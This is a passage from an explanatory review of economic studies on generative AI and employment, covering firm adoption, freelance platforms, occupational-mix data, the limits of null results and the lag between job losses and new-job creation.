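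Their result deserves less weight, partly because it comes from a white paper by Apollo Global Management, an investment company. The losses are largest among service workers and the lowest paid, while top earners show no clear effect. Low wages rose unusually fast just after the pandemic, so a return to normal could explain part of this pattern.

### Firms that adopted AI

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) measured what firms used AI for, whereas exposure scores describe what it could do. They searched online résumés for employees who built AI applications, used a language model to extract what each application did, and compared the descriptions with the official list of tasks in each occupation. They count a task as exposed in a firm if the firm built an application that does something similar.

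When a task's exposure in a firm was one standard deviation higher, the firm's demand for the related skills in its job advertisements fell by about 2 percent relative to other tasks. The comparison is between tasks in the same occupation, firm and year, so it comes as close to observing displacement as any of these studies.

The effect on an occupation's employment depends on how exposure is spread across its tasks. A customer service chatbot affects most of an agent's tasks, while software that files expense reports affects one task and leaves people more time for the others. Hampole and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's average exposure reduced its share of a firm's employment by about 14.5 percent over five years, while a one-standard-deviation increase in the concentration of exposure in a few tasks raised that share by about 7.5 percent.

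Fast-growing or well-run firms might both adopt AI and hire more for unrelated reasons. To deal with this, Hampole and colleagues used the universities each firm had long recruited from. If one bank hires mostly from a university that begins to turn out many AI graduates, and its rival does not, AI becomes cheaper for the first bank through no decision of its own. Using this method, they estimated that adopting AI raised a firm's revenue, productivity, profits and employment.

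This growth roughly cancelled the losses. Within firms, employment in the highest-paid occupations, which were the most exposed, fell by about 3.1 percent relative to employment in the lowest-paid ones. But the highest-paid occupations were also more common in the firms that adopted AI and grew, so their share of total employment rose slightly. Jobs in business, finance and engineering still lost nearly 2 percent of their employment share over five years. Some jobs with little exposure to AI, such as food preparation, also lost share because their employers adopted less AI and grew more slowly.

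The productivity effect in the adopting firms was thus large enough to roughly meet the break-even condition. It may have been smaller for the economy as a whole, since some of the adopters' growth probably came at the expense of rivals. The data cover 2010 to 2023, so almost all of the applications predate generative AI. The study is good evidence that displacement and growth can offset each other, but it provides little evidence on whether they do so now.

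### Freelance platforms

Displacement should appear sooner on freelancing websites than in regular employment. A client who wants a leaflet translated buys that one task rather than employing someone who also has other duties, and can stop buying without dismissing anyone.

*Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of firms' spending on AI, reviews the research on freelance platforms. It reports that demand for skills AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50 percent, while demand for work such as machine-learning programming and building chatbots held steady or rose. Freelancers in exposed occupations lost work and earnings. Some used ChatGPT to move into programming.

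The growth in chatbot building is a clear case of reinstatement, because clients pay for tasks that hardly existed before, but it does not necessarily help translators. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand for novices fell even in some kinds of freelance work that AI complements, which resembles the payroll results for young employees.

Esposito and Zhang cite a 2026 report by OpenAI and the freelance platform Upwork, which found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and more hours than comparable work, and that clients still pay people for tasks AI could perform. Both companies have a stake in these findings.

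Freelance data may overstate generative AI's effects on other workers. They cannot show what clients do with the money they save, or whether clients have moved the work to their own staff, who can now do it with a chatbot.

### The whole labour market

The Budget Lab at Yale University has tracked how quickly the mix of occupations across the American labour market has changed since ChatGPT's release. It measures the change as the share of workers who would have to switch occupation to restore the old mix. If clerks fell from 10 to 8 percent of all workers and nurses rose from 5 to 7 percent, with nothing else changing, that share would be 2 percent.

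Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* argues that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the jobs most at risk would be shrinking, and that they were not 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* reports that the mix of jobs was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but that this began before AI was in wide use. Occupations' exposure to AI had no clear relation to employment or unemployment.

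These findings date from October 2025. The Lab has since extended its comparison of more and less exposed occupations to the first quarter of 2026. Meng and Chen include this comparison among the studies that find no clear relative decline.

### What the null results exclude

A study can find no effect because there is none, or because its estimates are too imprecise to detect one. Meng and Chen calculate how much displacement is consistent with the null results.

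They start from surveys in which American workers report using generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, and saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. Over the period of the Budget Lab's comparison, each hour of AI use saved about 0.36 hours. Their benchmark, "full conversion", is the case in which employers turn all the saved time into lower employment. For each occupation they write

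Change in log employment = −q × share of working hours done with AI.

If AI has no effect on employment, q is zero. Under full conversion it is 0.36.

Meng and Chen then re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison with the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. Employment in exposed occupations grew by about 1.3 percent relative to others, with a confidence interval from −5.0 to +7.6 percent. Their figures imply that the share of work done with AI was about 13 percentage points higher in the exposed group. Full conversion would have lowered that group's relative employment by 0.36 × 13, or about 4.6 percent, which is within the confidence interval. The largest q that fits the data is 0.39.

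The null result therefore rules out only job losses larger than the time AI saved. It is consistent with no displacement, and also with employers cutting an hour of work for every hour saved. A second comparison, modelled on earlier work by Chandar, gives an upper limit of 0.45, which is above the benchmark of 0.35. In a third comparison, across 686 occupations, the margin of error would have to shrink by at least half before a similar result could rule out hour-for-hour cuts.

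The calculation assumes that AI use rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure. If use rose more than 10 percent more steeply than that, the Budget Lab comparison would rule out full conversion. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, use seems to rise much less steeply, which would let even more displacement go undetected. Meng and Chen also chose several details after seeing the results. In an earlier version, one variant ruled out full conversion, but it no longer did when they increased the number of simulated samples from 499 to nearly two million.

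The null results are still reassuring about the size of the losses so far. If workers have saved about 2 percent of their hours, turning all of that time into job cuts would have reduced total employment by about 2 percent, before any offsetting gains. The results are much weaker evidence of what employers do with saved time, which will matter more as people use AI for more of their work.

### Why losses may be recorded before gains

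A payroll count registers a lost job within a month. A new job may first require someone to start a firm, develop a product and find customers, and the work may not have an official name for years. Esposito and Zhang argue that official statistics therefore pick up displacement sooner than reinstatement. Both are affiliated with micro1, an AI company with an interest in the idea that the gains are still to come, but their historical evidence comes from public Census data.

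Between 1982 and 1998, as computers spread, American firms in their first year added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost a net average of about one million. In 1998, 42 percent of payroll jobs were at firms that had hired their first employees in 1978 or later. Five years after starting, each year's new firms together still had about 80 percent of their initial jobs.

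To connect this with automation, Esposito and Zhang compared industries by how many patents described work their employees did. By 1982, an industry with one standard deviation more exposure had lost an additional 5 percent of its 1978 employment at established firms, and new firms had made up less than 1 percentage point of that loss. By 1998, the additional loss was about 9 percent, and new firms had made up about 6 points of it. The early loss is statistically clear, but the margins of error on the later figures are larger than the estimates.

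New firms are also only a rough measure of reinstatement. A new restaurant adds jobs for cooks without adding new tasks, and new tasks often appear inside existing firms.

Esposito and Zhang then model AI as making existing products cheaper to produce immediately, while firms need time to sell more of them and to develop new ones. In the model, if AI's efficiency improved by 50 percent overnight, paid hours would fall by 4.6 percent and recover after about three years. If the same improvement arrived over seven years, which is closer to the actual pace of AI adoption, hours would fall by only about 0.2 percent and recover in about the seventh year. Whether hours end up above or below their starting point depends mainly on how much extra leisure people choose as they become richer.

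Esposito and Zhang compared these predictions with records of job gains and losses at workplaces in 72 industries up to the first quarter of 2026. Industries one standard deviation more exposed to language models lost 1.1 points more employment at existing workplaces, with a standard error of 1.9, so the difference could easily be zero. Exposed industries did not gain more jobs at new workplaces either. The model predicts this pattern when AI spreads gradually, but Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls. The data are evidence against a sudden shock, because a 4.6 percent fall in total hours would have been obvious.

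The first signs of job creation come from the founding of new firms. Two studies that Esposito and Zhang cite find 10 to 20 percent more new firms in industries where AI can help with the tasks of starting a business. These firms tend to be small, and some founders may work for years without hiring anyone.

The payroll study could miss these jobs because it follows firms that already existed in January 2021. If a start-up hires a junior programmer an older firm would have employed, the study records a loss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues get similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but the sample includes few firms with under ten employees, so the newest firms are still largely missing.
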